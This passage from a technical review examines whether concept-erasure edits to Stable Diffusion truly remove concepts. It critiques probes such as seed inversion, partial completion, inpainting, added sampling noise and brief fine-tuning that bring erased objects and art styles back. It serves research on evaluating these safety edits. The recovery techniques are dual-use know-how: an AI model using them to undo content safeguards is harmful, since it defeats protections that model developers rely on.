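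Rusanovsky and colleagues take ratios below 1 as a sign that a method blocked the text without forgetting the concept. But the ratio for tench is 0.52 in the original model too, so the low value seems to come from the choice of pictures.

### Many seeds for one picture

An erasure method might try to redirect the seed that leads to a picture of a church. To find out whether this could work, Rusanovsky and colleagues looked for several seeds that produce the same church picture. They started from an unrelated COCO photograph, found a latent that the decoder turns into that photograph, and adjusted it until the decoder produced the church picture instead. They then inverted the adjusted latent to get a seed. Starting from a different photograph gave a different seed.

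They did this for five pictures per concept, with at least ten seeds each. For churches, the average cosine distance between seeds was about 0.62, on a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means perpendicular. The seeds for one picture all lay at nearly the same distance from the seed found by direct inversion, as if on a sphere around it. For a single picture of a garbage truck, they found 1,000 distinct seeds in an ESD model from which garbage trucks had supposedly been erased. The reconstructions were worse than with direct inversion. For churches, PSNR fell to about 23 dB, below their threshold for high quality.

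Blocking such seeds one by one would be hopeless. But much of their variety seems to come from the decoder, which can turn quite different latents into nearly the same picture. When Rusanovsky and colleagues instead drew ten latents from the small range that the encoder assigns to one picture, the seeds were practically identical. Erasure edits do not normally change the decoder, and the distances between seeds were almost the same in the original model, so the number of seeds is weak evidence of what an edit left behind in the denoising network.

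### Whether a reconstruction shows knowledge of the concept

Song and colleagues explain why inversion works. A DDIM step is one step of Euler's method, a standard way of solving differential equations numerically, so with small enough steps one can follow the equation from picture to noise and back. Any network whose predictions change smoothly from one latent to the next should return roughly the picture it started from, even if it has learned nothing about the picture's subject. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence of residual knowledge by itself, and the case for such knowledge has to rest on the seed being likely.

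The likelihood measure only partly supports that conclusion. It depends solely on the sum of the squared numbers in the seed, so rearranging them doesn't change the score, and a seed containing the outline of a steeple could score the same as pure noise. ReNoise also pushes its noise predictions towards typical statistics, whatever the picture shows. The score depends on the inversion settings too. With more rounds of refinement per step, the NLL eventually drops sharply. For one church picture, using ten rounds instead of five lowered the PSNR from 26.3 to 16.9 dB.

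To test whether inversion is too powerful for this purpose, Rusanovsky and colleagues cut a photograph of a church into small patches, shuffled them, and inverted the result with a model from which churches had been erased. The seed was less likely than that of the intact photograph (an NLL of 23,890 against 23,050), and the reconstruction reached a PSNR of only 15 dB. In another test, they made a picture from an extremely unlikely seed, with an NLL of about 80 million. Inverting that picture gave a seed with an ordinary NLL of about 24,000, and only the PSNR of 19.64 dB indicated a problem.

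PSNR and likelihood together can flag a picture unlike anything in the training data. But a mosaic of shuffled patches is much harder for a model to reproduce than a picture of an erased concept. As with Concept Inversion, a model that has lost the concept of a church might still build a picture of one from familiar parts, here by following a detailed seed. Both tests also rely on single pictures.

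"Likely" is a relative term here too. In the one example the paper plots, the concept's seeds average 24,400, more than ten standard deviations above random noise, and the reference seeds lie even further out. Random sampling would practically never produce either. The ratio $d$ does not show this, because it divides one large distance by another.

The usual check samples seeds at random. Under Lu and colleagues' definition, a concept can count as removed even if a few rare seeds still lead to it. Rusanovsky and colleagues' criterion is stricter because it doesn't allow even one likely seed to lead to the concept, but a test of it has to start from seeds the model might really receive.

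The COCO photographs do not resolve this either, because they mostly show things that Stable Diffusion can draw. They indicate how the probe behaves when the model has the relevant knowledge. A negative control would need pictures of something the model cannot have learned, or an untrained network like the one Xiang and colleagues used in 2026.

### With and without the erased model's weights

In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) compared fitted word vectors and inverted seeds on the same erased models, using a detector instead of a likelihood measure. They erased ten object classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks, with ESD, UCE and Receler, which trains against adversarial prompts. The original model generated 150 pictures per class for the probes, and the detector found the right object in 96.1 per cent of those pictures.

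Textual inversion fitted each word vector to a single picture. A tester with full access to the erased model fits the vector on that model, but one without access has to fit it on the original model and hope that it also works on the erased one.

| Input to the erased model | ESD (%) | UCE (%) | Receler (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept's name | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Vector fitted on the erased model | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
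| Vector fitted on the original model | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| The same, with noise added to the picture first | 74.0 | 54.2 | 15.1 |

The added noise contains no information about airplanes or cats, yet it raises ESD's rate from 41.2 to 74.0 per cent. Weng and colleagues suggest that the noise shifts the meaning of the fitted vector, which would be consistent with the earlier finding that an edit aimed at "a bird" does not work on a "red bird". Since a noisier picture should give the model less information about the object, this increase is better evidence of residual knowledge than the higher rates in the row for full access.

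For the seeds, they used DDIM inversion with four prompts: empty text, the word "image", the word "object" and the concept's name. Here, full access means inverting the picture with the erased model itself, and no access means inverting it with the original. Weng and colleagues report these recovery rates, in per cent:

| Prompt | ESD, full access | ESD, no access | UCE, full access | UCE, no access | Receler, full access | Receler, no access |
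|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 92.9 | 57.3 | 94.9 | 95.2 | 94.4 | 79.0 |
| "image" | 70.7 | 40.7 | 74.7 | 58.9 | 77.3 | 44.8 |
| "object" | 55.7 | 53.1 | 47.9 | 36.9 | 56.9 | 54.4 |
| Concept's name | 57.5 | 39.5 | 91.2 | 34.7 | 59.7 | 28.0 |

With full access and an empty prompt, all three erasure methods fail almost completely, including Receler, which had withstood adversarial prompts. Weng and colleagues see this as a sign that the methods disrupt the link between text and image without fully erasing the concept.

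The other rows suggest a simpler explanation for the high rates, which seem to depend heavily on how faithfully the model can copy the picture. With an empty prompt, the two predictions in classifier-free guidance are the same, so guidance has no effect and generation closely retraces the inversion. With any other prompt, guidance takes effect and moves generation away from that path. The word "image" lowers the rates by 17 to 22 points, even though it has nothing to do with airplanes or cats. With full access, "object" lowers them even more than the erased name does.

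UCE fits this reading. It changes only how the model handles text, so the model should behave much like the original when the prompt is empty. With an empty prompt, a seed from the original model works about as well as one from the erased model (95.2 and 94.9 per cent). If the edit made the concept's name act like an empty phrase, that would also explain the 91.2 per cent when the prompt is the name.

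The test is more informative about the edit when it is run without access to the erased model, because the seed then comes from the original model and only the generation runs on the erased one. ESD's rate drops to 57.3 per cent in this setting, so ESD must have changed how the network handles these latents even without text. But the same drop might occur for pictures of unrelated objects, and Weng and colleagues report no such comparison. When they took the seeds from Stable Diffusion 1.5 instead of 1.4, ESD's rate went back up to 89.9 per cent. They suggest that these seeds fall outside the region where the edit suppresses the concept.

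Weng and colleagues also propose a defence called IRECE. About a fifth of the way through generation, it uses cross-attention to locate the object in the latent and replaces that area with fresh noise. With full access and an empty prompt, this lowers the recovery rate from 92.9 to 35.1 per cent for ESD, from 94.4 to 42.2 for Receler and from 94.9 to 54.5 for UCE. In many cases, the erased model could not redraw the object from its surroundings alone, and the recovery had depended on what the latent still held from the original picture. The drop does not show that the erased models had lost the concept, because the original model might also fill the gap with something else when it has no prompt.

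## 2024 to 2025: giving the model part of the picture, or more noise

An inverted seed contains a complete picture in another form, so it is hard to tell how much the erased model adds. In *Unlearning or Concealment?*, Sharma, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) supplied only the beginning of a picture. The original model ran the first steps of generation, and the erased model completed the rest from the unfinished latent. If the finished picture shows a church, the erased model was able to add whatever the latent still lacked.

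### Letting the original model start the picture

Both models receive the same prompt, which names the concept, and the tester chooses what share of the steps the original model runs. Sharma and colleagues call this share the partial diffusion ratio, $\psi$. They used 100 steps and ratios from 0.001 to 0.55. At a ratio of 0.25, Van Gogh's style came back in a version of *Starry Night* with ESD-x, and the style of the illustrator Greg Rutkowski came back in a picture of a dragon with Ablating Concepts.

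A latent at that stage still looks like static. Under Stable Diffusion's standard noise schedule, the clean picture has a weight, $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, of about 0.24 in the mixture, and the noise has a weight of about 0.97. But averaging over an area cancels much of the noise and keeps the picture's layout. Over a block of 8 by 8 latent positions, which covers 64 by 64 pixels, the noise shrinks to an eighth of its size, or about 0.12, so large light and dark areas already stand out. The original model has roughly set the layout, and the erased model has to add the rest.

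To see how much a model can add without having been trained on the concept, Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 twice on a collection of flower pictures, once with desert roses and once without. They call the version without them the gold model, because it represents a perfect erasure. When the version trained on desert roses started a picture and the gold model finished it, the result was fairly abstract at low ratios but a recognisable desert rose from a ratio of about 0.55. Recovering a concept at such a high ratio is therefore no evidence that an erased model retains it, while recovering it at 0.25 may be.

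This is close to a negative control, but the threshold could be wrong in either direction. Stable Diffusion 1.4's original training data probably included desert roses from the web, and a model never trained on them might need more than 55 per cent of the steps. Other concepts might need less, since a model that can draw town halls could perhaps finish a church early. Sharma and colleagues tested one flower and give sample images instead of a recovery rate.

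They also offer a proof that, for any erased model, some ratio between 0 and 1 brings the concept back with high probability. The latent contains almost no information about the concept at the start and a lot at the end, so at some point it must contain enough. But this would hold even if the erased model retained nothing of the concept. At a ratio of 0.99, the original model has already drawn the painting, and a network never trained on a Van Gogh would only have to remove the remaining noise.

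The paper's two new scores are also hard to use. For one, Sharma and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the original model's pictures from the erased model's, so it may react to differences unrelated to the concept. The other score compares image features, and Sharma and colleagues changed how they interpreted it. They first read a score of 0.02 as a sign of effective erasure by SDD, a method that trains the concept's name to act like a blank prompt. In a later version of the paper, they read the same score as a sign of failure.

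### Two accounts of what an erasure does

Lu and colleagues took up partial completion in May 2025 and added other probes, in order to compare avoidance with removal. The difference is easiest to see in terms of probabilities. With guidance at scale $s$, a model favours images roughly in proportion to

$$P(x)\,P(c \mid x)^{s}$$

where $P(x)$ is how likely the model is to generate image $x$ without a prompt, and $P(c \mid x)$ is how strongly it connects that image with the prompt $c$. Avoidance changes the second factor for the concept's name. Removal lowers the first factor for every image that shows the concept.

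Suppose one in 1,000 of the original model's unprompted pictures shows a church. After pure avoidance, the rate is still one in 1,000, but the word "church" no longer raises it. After removal, the rate is close to zero, and the word may still steer the model towards churches even though the model can't produce them. The preprint described removal as making the concept less likely. Lu and colleagues specify in the abstract of the conference version that removal lowers the concept's unconditional likelihood, potentially until the concept is gone entirely.

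One could test this directly by generating many thousands of unprompted pictures and counting the churches. Lu and colleagues instead derive predictions that can be tested with fewer images. If the model only avoids a concept, the concept should come back when the tester supplies other cues, and the model should draw a wide variety of things in its place. If the concept has been removed, no probe should bring it back, its name should produce the closest thing the model is still likely to draw, and related concepts should be damaged more than they would be by avoidance.

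These are the two ends of a range, and an edit can do some of both. A low likelihood of drawing something also doesn't mean the model is unable to draw it. A model might almost never draw a church unprompted and still be able to finish one that another model has started.

### Completion after 5 or 10 steps

Lu and colleagues used 50 steps and let the original model run the first 5 or 10, which corresponds to ratios of 0.1 and 0.2. Both are well below the point at which the gold model could draw a desert rose. The clean picture's weight in the latent is only about 0.13 after 5 steps and 0.21 after 10. When the original model finishes its own pictures, the detector finds the object in 78.0 per cent. These are the rates when an erased model finishes them:

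| Method | Original model runs 5 steps (%) | Original model runs 10 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 42.7 | 62.1 |
| ESD-x | 37.8 | 54.8 |
| RECE | 36.5 | 45.4 |
| ESD-u | 32.5 | 36.9 |
| STEREO | 3.2 | 21.2 |
| Task vector | 2.4 | 6.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.1 | 3.2 |

After five steps, four methods are above 30 per cent and the other three are below 4, though all seven look successful when the prompt alone names the concept. RECE is one of the four, even though it had largely withstood the search for real words.

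UCE's rate is a useful baseline. Lu and colleagues ran UCE with an empty phrase as the guide concept, so the edited model should treat the erased name much like a blank prompt. Guidance then has little effect, and the remaining 45 steps are close to what the original model would do without a prompt. The 42.7 per cent is therefore roughly how often five steps commit a model to the object when its knowledge of images is intact. The rates for ESD-x and RECE are close to that, while the rate for gradient ascent is far from it.

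ESD's figures probably understate what its models can draw. Lu and colleagues kept the concept's name in the prompt throughout, and ESD trains the model to move away from the concept when it receives that name. The ESD-u model therefore steers away from the half-formed object in every remaining step, yet still produces it in about a third of the pictures. This may also be why five more steps from the original model raise ESD-u's rate by only 4 points, compared with 19 for UCE. Running the later steps with a blank prompt would separate what the model can draw from the effect of the name.

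STEREO's result changes most between the two columns, from 3.2 per cent, which looks like removal, to 21.2 per cent, which does not. The model may still encode the object but need a clearer cue to generate it. Alternatively, the original model may have supplied enough by the tenth step for a model that encodes little about the object to finish it. But ten steps are evidently not enough for just any model to produce the object, since the models from task vectors and gradient ascent received equally advanced latents and completed only 6.1 and 3.2 per cent.

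The choice of detector could inflate all these rates. Lu and colleagues describe it as a ResNet-50 trained on Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with only ten classes. "Church" may well be the best of those ten labels for any large building, so an erased model that turned the outline of a church into a town hall could count as having recovered churches. This matters more for completion than for an ordinary prompt, because the original model has already fixed a layout that makes some kind of building likely.

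### Filling a hole in the picture

Another way to give the model part of a picture is inpainting, in which the model fills in a missing piece. Lu and colleagues generated pictures of each concept with Stable Diffusion 1.4, covered a square in the centre and had the erased models fill it in. If the concept is completely erased, the model shouldn't be able to fill the gap correctly.

| Model | Detector, whole picture (%) | CLIP score, inside the square |
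|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.7 | 29.5 |
| UCE | 69.1 | 26.9 |
| ESD-x | 69.1 | 26.8 |
| RECE | 68.2 | 26.3 |
| Task vector | 66.8 | 25.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 61.7 | 24.8 |
| ESD-u | 68.5 | 23.9 |
| STEREO | 63.8 | 22.7 |

The fall in the detector's rate from 77.7 per cent to between 61.7 and 69.1 per cent is weak evidence of what the erased models can still generate, although every method fails badly by this measure. The square covers 225 by 225 pixels of a 512 by 512 picture, or 19 per cent of the area. The detector also uses the other 81 per cent, which came from the original model and may include a steeple or the cab of a garbage truck. Filling the square with plain grey might give a similar rate.

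The CLIP score in the last column covers only the part of the image that the model filled in, and every erased model scores below the original. For comparison, images that the erased models generated from the concept's name scored between 19.6 and 24.3, although those scores are for whole images. For the filled-in part, ESD-u and STEREO score within that range, gradient ascent scores just above it, and UCE and ESD-x score about halfway between its upper end and the original model. The standard deviations are 2 to 3 points, so small differences in the ranking mean little.

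It is also unclear which methods three of the scores belong to. *Where Do Erased Concepts Go in Diffusion Models?*, an earlier workshop paper by Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, gives 23.92 for gradient ascent, 24.81 for task vectors and 25.91 for ESD-u. The later paper gives the same three numbers, rounded, for ESD-u, gradient ascent and task vectors respectively, while the scores for UCE and ESD-x are unchanged. One of the two tables probably has its labels mixed up.

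In the workshop paper, the two methods that Lu and colleagues count as removal have the lowest scores, as their account predicts. In the later table, ESD-u fills the gap worse than either of them, although Lu and colleagues count it as avoidance. The later text does remark that task vectors fill the gap about as well as less robust methods, which matches the later table. It also describes the results of gradient ascent and STEREO as having little or no meaningful content, and STEREO has the lowest score in the only table that includes it.

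Inpainting is particularly weak evidence for art styles. Lu and colleagues point out that the task-vector model still completes a recognisable *Starry Night*, even though it had resisted fitted word vectors. But the swirls and colours run up to the edge of the masked square, so a model could continue them inwards using a general ability to match the surrounding image, without necessarily having learned Van Gogh's style. A tester can cover the part of an object that identifies it, but a style is present everywhere in the picture, so whatever remains visible still shows it.

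### Adding noise during generation

Unlike completion and inpainting, the noise probe of Lu and colleagues uses no material from a model that can generate the concept. The erased model starts from random noise with the ordinary prompt, and the tester adds extra noise after every step.

It modifies the general form of the DDIM step, which allows for some fresh noise $\epsilon_t$:

$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\hat\epsilon + \sigma_t\,\epsilon_t$$

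When $\sigma_t$ is zero, the procedure is deterministic. The usual random version sets

$$\sigma_t^2 = \frac{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\left(1-\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\right)$$

In either case, the squared weights of the predicted noise and the fresh noise add up to $1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}$, which is the amount of noise the network expects at the next step. The probe multiplies the fresh noise by a factor $\gamma$ (Lu and colleagues write $\eta$):

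$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat z_0 + \sqrt{\left|1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}-\gamma\sigma_t^2\right|}\;\hat\epsilon + \gamma\sigma_t\,\epsilon_t$$

The absolute value is needed because a large $\gamma$ can make the number under the root negative. As long as that number is positive, the squared weights now add up to $1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}+\gamma(\gamma-1)\sigma_t^2$. For any $\gamma$ above 1, the latent is therefore noisier than those the network was trained on at that timestep.

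In the earlier example, $\bar\alpha$ went from 0.36 to 0.64, the estimated clean value was 1, and the predicted noise was 0.5. The deterministic step gave 1.1. With ordinary random sampling ($\gamma = 1$), the result is 0.97 plus a random number with a standard deviation of 0.50. With $\gamma = 1.34$, it is 0.89 plus a random number with a standard deviation of 0.66, so the latent depends less on the model's prediction and more on random noise.

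Lu and colleagues reason that if an edit only steers the model away from a concept, it does so along the usual path of the generation. Added noise moves the latent off that path, and from some of the places it reaches, the model may generate churches again. They tried six values of $\gamma$ from 1.0 to 1.85 and scaled the added noise by four further factors from 1.00 to 1.04, which gave 24 pictures per prompt. The pictures were too noisy with $\gamma$ above 1.85 and blurry with it below 0.95. Of the 24, they kept the picture with the highest CLIP score for the concept.

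For three of the methods, an appendix also reports the rate with ordinary random sampling. It used DDPM, the standard random procedure:

| Method | Ordinary random sampling (%) | Noise probe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 20.4 | 30.7 |
| ESD-u | 13.0 | 27.7 |
| UCE | 16.9 | 21.9 |
| RECE | – | 13.0 |
| Task vector | – | 11.0 |
| Gradient ascent | – | 2.7 |
| STEREO | – | 1.1 |

The middle column may be the most informative result in this group of experiments. With the deterministic procedure, the erased name brought back the object in only 1.0 to 4.4 per cent of pictures from these three models. With ordinary random sampling, the figure is 13 to 20 per cent. The tester supplies only the prompt and random numbers, neither of which contains a church, so the churches must come from the weights. The comparison is a little uneven because the appendix averages over ten objects and three art styles,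 while the rates by name cover only the objects. Still, the result of the usual check can evidently depend a good deal on the choice of sampler.

Beyond that, the extra noise adds 5 points for UCE, 10 for ESD-x and 15 for ESD-u. Some of this gain must come from keeping the best of 24 pictures, since more tries raise the chance of a hit even if no single picture is more likely to show the object. It is unclear from the appendix whether the ordinary samplers also had 24 tries. If they had only one, the extra tries alone may explain UCE's 5-point gain.

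The CLIP scores in the appendix can't settle the matter. The appendix lists noise-probe scores of 27.99 for ESD-u, 30.56 for ESD-x and 30.65 for UCE, compared with 25.80 to 26.81 for random sampling. But the three noise-probe scores are identical to the workshop paper's scores for fitted word vectors, and the later paper's main results give 27.7, 28.0 and 27.8 for the noise probe. The appendix scores therefore look like a copying mistake. With the figures from the main results, the gain over random sampling is between 1 and 2 points, and some gain is expected anyway when the probe selects its pictures by CLIP score.

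The noise probe also ranks the methods differently from completion. Completion worked best on UCE, but added noise recovers more of the erased concept from both ESD-x and ESD-u than from UCE. This fits how the methods edit the model. When UCE turns the concept's name into something like a blank prompt, little is left to steer a latent with added noise towards churches. Completion doesn't need that steering, because the original model has already started the picture. ESD adjusts the network's predictions on latents that arise while the model responds to the concept's name, and extra noise may lead to latents where the adjustment is weaker.

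Lu and colleagues stress that the noise probe sometimes succeeds where fitted word vectors and adversarial prompts both fail, and show a church as an example. In the preprint they name gradient ascent and STEREO as models where this happened, but on the page for the conference version they name UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u. The rates for gradient ascent and STEREO, 2.7 and 1.1 per cent, are so low that a few mislabelled pictures could account for much of them.

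### What a positive probability can prove

An appendix to the preprint sketches a proof that added noise can bring back an erased concept. It starts from two assumptions. The first is that in some regions of the latent space the erased model's predictions still contain a weak signal of the concept. The second is that we can treat generation as a continuous process, which follows an ordinary differential equation without noise and a stochastic one with it:

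$$dz = f_\theta(z,t)\,dt + \gamma\,dW_t$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the movement that the model's predictions produce and $W_t$ is Brownian motion, the continuous version of repeated random kicks.

The argument then has three steps. Without noise, the latent never enters the regions with the residual signal, so the erased model has no chance of generating the concept. With noise, the latent has some chance of entering those regions, by a theorem of Stroock and Varadhan about which paths a stochastic equation can follow. In those regions, the residual signal gives the model some chance of drawing the concept, so the probability of getting a church is greater than zero.

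The first assumption takes for granted what the probe is supposed to test. If some latents make the erased model predict churches, the model has residual knowledge, and noise isn't needed to show it.

The conclusion holds even without the assumption. Each noisy step adds a random number drawn from a bell curve to every entry of the latent, and a bell curve gives every range of values some probability. Any small region of latents, including one whose members all decode to churches, therefore has a nonzero chance of coming up. This is equally true of a network with random weights. But the chance is too small to matter in practice. If each of the 16,384 numbers in a latent had a one-in-two chance of falling in the required range, all of them would do so about once in $10^{4932}$ attempts.

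The first step of the argument is also doubtful. Lu and colleagues found the erased objects in up to 4.4 per cent of pictures made with the deterministic procedure, so the chance of one appearing without added noise is small but not zero. The starting seed is still random, and some seeds lead to a church even when the rest of the process is deterministic.

To distinguish a model with residual knowledge from one without, a proof would need a lower limit on the probability for the first and an upper limit for the second. The experiment comes closer to this than the proof sketch does, because it measures rates. A rate of 20 per cent from a single try is far higher than random numbers alone could produce. However, the experiment lacks the same measurement on a model that never learned the concept, which would show how often the detector finds the concept in that model's pictures by chance.

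### What the model draws instead

The last test in the preprint, which Lu and colleagues call dynamic concept tracing, measures how a model's images change as the erasure gets stronger, without trying to recover the concept. They made several versions of each erased model, from a slight edit to the full one, and prompted each with the concept's name. For each concept and strength, they generated 25 images, converted them to CLIP vectors, and measured how far the average vector had moved from the original model's average.

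With gradient ascent and task vectors, the distance grows roughly in proportion to the strength of the edit. With ESD-x and ESD-u, each increase in strength adds less distance than the last. On the conference version's page, Lu and colleagues describe the same contrast in the images, where gradient ascent and task vectors degrade Van Gogh's style continuously, while the ESD models switch more abruptly to something else.

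The workshop paper also measured how much the 25 images differ from one another. With gradient ascent they stay about as similar as before, with ESD they become more varied as the erasure proceeds, and with task vectors the result is in between. For example, after gradient ascent erased English springer spaniels, the model tended to draw one particular kind of dog, and it kept drawing that kind when the group tried to bring the spaniel back. Lu and colleagues call such a replacement a memory sink.

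The two accounts predict this pattern. If gradient ascent has made spaniels unlikely but the name still guides the model, the model should generate the most similar animal that is still likely. If ESD has cut the link between name and image, the model should generate all sorts of things, much as it does without a prompt.

There are other possible explanations, though. The variety under ESD follows fairly directly from its training target, which makes the concept's name push images away from the concept instead of toward it, and images can move away in many directions. The variety therefore shows what ESD does to the name, which we already knew from the formula. The uniformity under gradient ascent might arise because the model is damaged and produces less varied images for any prompt. To rule this out, one would have to measure how varied its images of unrelated concepts are.

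Lu and colleagues acknowledge that avoidance can also produce a consistent replacement. Ablating Concepts and MACE deliberately do this by linking the erased name to a substitute. A model that drew a generic dog whenever it was asked for a spaniel would look like removal in this test, even if its knowledge of spaniels were intact.

In the workshop paper, Lu and colleagues also tested where the replacements come from. They took images of four replacements, fitted a word vector to each in both the original and the edited model, and generated 100 pictures from every vector. The original model reproduced three of the four more closely than the edited model did. For the dog that replaced the springer spaniel, the average distance from the reference was 2.58 in the original model and 6.81 in the edited one. They conclude that the replacements already existed in the original model. That is plausible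 for an ordinary dog, but fitted word vectors can also make a model draw things it never had a word for, so the test would probably have given a similar result for many other pictures.

The workshop paper also gives another possible explanation for the robustness of gradient ascent and task vectors. Neither method is tied to the concept's name, so they may simply miss fewer phrases. Lu and colleagues consider this compatible with their own account and leave open whether a method that starts from a prompt could remove the concept.

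### Low recovery rates in damaged models

Gradient ascent and STEREO resist the probes best, but they also did the most damage in the usual check, with accuracies on unrelated concepts of 52.2 and 52.8 per cent against 75.0 for UCE. A model that draws everything worse will also draw churches worse under any probe. On their first project page, Lu and colleagues present this damage as a trade-off for robustness. For a tester, it is unclear how much of a low recovery rate is due to the damage.

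The original model scores about 78 per cent on unrelated objects, so after gradient ascent the model retains about two thirds of its ability to draw them. If this general damage were the edit's only effect on churches, the model should also complete them about two thirds as often as a less damaged one. Two thirds of UCE's 62.1 per cent is about 41 per cent, but the actual figure is 3.2. By this rough estimate, most of the gap between 62.1 and 3.2 per cent must be specific to the erased concept, or at least to things like it.

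STEREO supports this, because it shows that equal damage does not produce equal resistance. It damages the model almost exactly as much as gradient ascent does, but after the original model has run ten steps, the model erased with STEREO completes the erased object nearly seven times as often.

But the estimate depends on which concepts count as unrelated. Lu and colleagues tested each erased model on the twelve other concepts in their set, with ten images each. For a model with churches erased, these include golf balls, tench and Picasso's style, but nothing that resembles a church. If gradient ascent had destroyed the model's ability to draw stone buildings in general, this test would hardly detect it, and no probe would bring churches back. The method would have removed churches, but only by removing much more than the concept's name suggests. The damage does not always spread so far,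 as indicated by the model that drew another dog in place of the spaniel.

None of the seven methods strongly resists the erased object's return while doing little damage to other concepts. The four that score above 70 per cent on unrelated concepts all let the object return in more than 30 per cent of completions after five steps, and the three that keep this figure below 4 per cent score between 52 and 61. Lu and colleagues suggest that lowering the likelihood of one concept distorts the likelihood of related ones. If a church consists largely of features that other buildings share, some damage may be unavoidable. The damage may also just reflect how crude these methods are. Gradient ascent has no term in its loss that protects other concepts, and Lu and colleagues stopped it after only 10 updates for springer spaniels and garbage trucks.

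Having the original model start pictures of golf balls, and measuring how often the model without churches can finish them, would help to separate resistance from damage. If gradient ascent's model finishes golf balls normally but almost never finishes churches, its 3.2 per cent reflects the erasure. If it fails at both, the figure mainly shows that the model is bad at finishing pictures started by another model.

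## 2025: retraining the erased model briefly to see how fast the concept returns

The probes so far change only the erased model's input or the way it generates images. Another kind of test changes the model's weights by training it a little further. A network learning churches from scratch needs many examples and many small changes to its weights. If a few minutes of training bring churches back, the weights may have kept most of what they held before the edit. *From Dormant to Deleted*, by Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, cites an earlier measure based on this idea, "time to relearn", which counts the training steps a model needs to reacquire what it had forgotten.

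### Training on the concept itself

In *Erased or Dormant?* (May 2025), Ping Liu and Chi Zhang erased ten objects and five painters' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD and UCE. They then tried two ways of undoing each edit.

One of them, reverse-guided fine-tuning, turns ESD's training target around. Instead of subtracting the direction that the concept's name adds, it adds that direction to the prediction for a broader anchor concept $c^*$, such as "building" for "church":

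$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,c^*,t) + \gamma\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\big]$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the strength. Liu and Zhang trained the attention layers of the erased model for about 200 steps to match this target when the prompt is "church".

The other is DreamBooth, a personalisation technique for teaching a generator a particular subject, such as someone's dog, from a few pictures. Like textual inversion, it ties the pictures to a word, but it also changes the network's weights. A second term in the loss uses pictures of the general class (other dogs) to preserve what the model has already learned. These runs took 500 steps, at a tenth of the learning rate.

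These are the average rates at which ResNet-50 found the ten objects:

| Stage | ESD (%) | UCE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| After erasure | 0.5 | 11.2 |
| After reverse-guided fine-tuning | 76.7 | 48.8 |
| After DreamBooth | 47.0 | 58.3 |

Liu and Zhang report 59.03 per cent in the text for reverse-guided fine-tuning on UCE, but the ten individual rates average 48.8 per cent. They conclude that both methods suppress a concept without eliminating the model's ability to draw it.

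The return to full strength after ESD seems to be the best evidence for this, but its value depends on which model supplies the predictions in the target, which the paper leaves unclear. In the earlier example, the original model predicted 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 for "church", and ESD trained the second prediction towards -0.1. If the original model supplies the predictions, the bracket is $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$ and points towards churches. If the erased model does, the bracket is $-0.1 - 0.2 = -0.3$, and training would push the model even further away from churches. The original model was therefore probably the source, at least for ESD. In that case, every training step passed on some of the original model's knowledge of churches, about as directly as training on photographs would.

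The results for UCE are also hard to reconcile with the idea that a quick return means the weights are intact. UCE changes only two kinds of matrix, so its models should recover at least as easily as ESD's. Yet reverse-guided fine-tuning restored tench to only 4.5 per cent with UCE, compared with 72.0 per cent with ESD. The rate after a fixed number of steps seems to depend partly on how well the training method suits the edit.

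Training with DreamBooth can even make the concept appear less often. After erasure with UCE, the model still drew golf balls in 68.5 per cent of pictures, but after DreamBooth it drew them in only 15.0 per cent. A low rate after DreamBooth is therefore poor evidence that the model has lost the concept.

Liu and Zhang used CLIP similarity to measure art styles. Erasure with ESD lowered the average score from 0.219 to 0.093. Reverse-guided fine-tuning raised it to 0.217, while DreamBooth raised it to 0.666. Caravaggio's style reached 0.971 with DreamBooth, compared with 0.226 in the original model. Liu and Zhang attribute the excess over the original scores to the explicit guidance from the training pictures, which implies that the test supplied part of the style. But the DreamBooth scores are suspiciously high. Lu and colleagues found an average of about 0.30 on the same scale when they compared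 the unedited model's pictures with matching phrases, so the DreamBooth scores may come from a different kind of comparison.

The paper also reports that, for cassette players, training on one graphics card took 245 seconds with DreamBooth and 369 seconds with reverse-guided fine-tuning. The test therefore takes little compute, but these times don't measure how quickly the concept returned, because the runs had a set length.

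*Concept Score Relearning* (2026) later applied a single training objective of this kind to both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX.1-dev, which belong to different model families.

### Training on pictures without the concept

A church that appears after DreamBooth retraining may have come from the tester's pictures, as with Concept Inversion. Liu and Zhang propose that a concept was never truly removed if small changes to the weights and the prompt give the model a nonzero probability of generating it. Without a limit on the size of those changes, a model never trained on churches would also be judged to contain the concept.

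Training on pictures that do not show the concept avoids much of the problem. If no golf ball appears in the training pictures and the model draws one afterwards, most of what it needed must already have been in the weights. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), a paper on language models, states that in theory a perfectly unlearned model should not relearn the target from material that does not contain it.

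In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) briefly retrained image generators from which a concept had been erased to see how fast it returned. For golf balls, they had GPT-4o list ten subjects, ranging from closely related ones such as golf clubs and driving ranges to yoga mats and piano keyboards. According to the paper's supplement, they made 50 pictures of each subject with Stable Diffusion 3. They used negative prompts to keep golf balls out of the closely related pictures and a classifier to discard any that still contained one. They then trained each erased model on one subject after another, from most to least similar, with eight passes through each set of pictures.

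To measure the return, they prompted for golf balls and applied a classifier trained to tell golf balls from similar objects. It found them in 98 per cent of the original model's pictures. The rates for the erased models, each based on 100 pictures, were as follows:

| Method | Before training (%) | After 4 subjects (%) | After 7 subjects (%) | After 10 subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating Concepts | 63 | 63 | 95 | 96 |
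| ESD-u | 0 | 34 | 53 | 54 |
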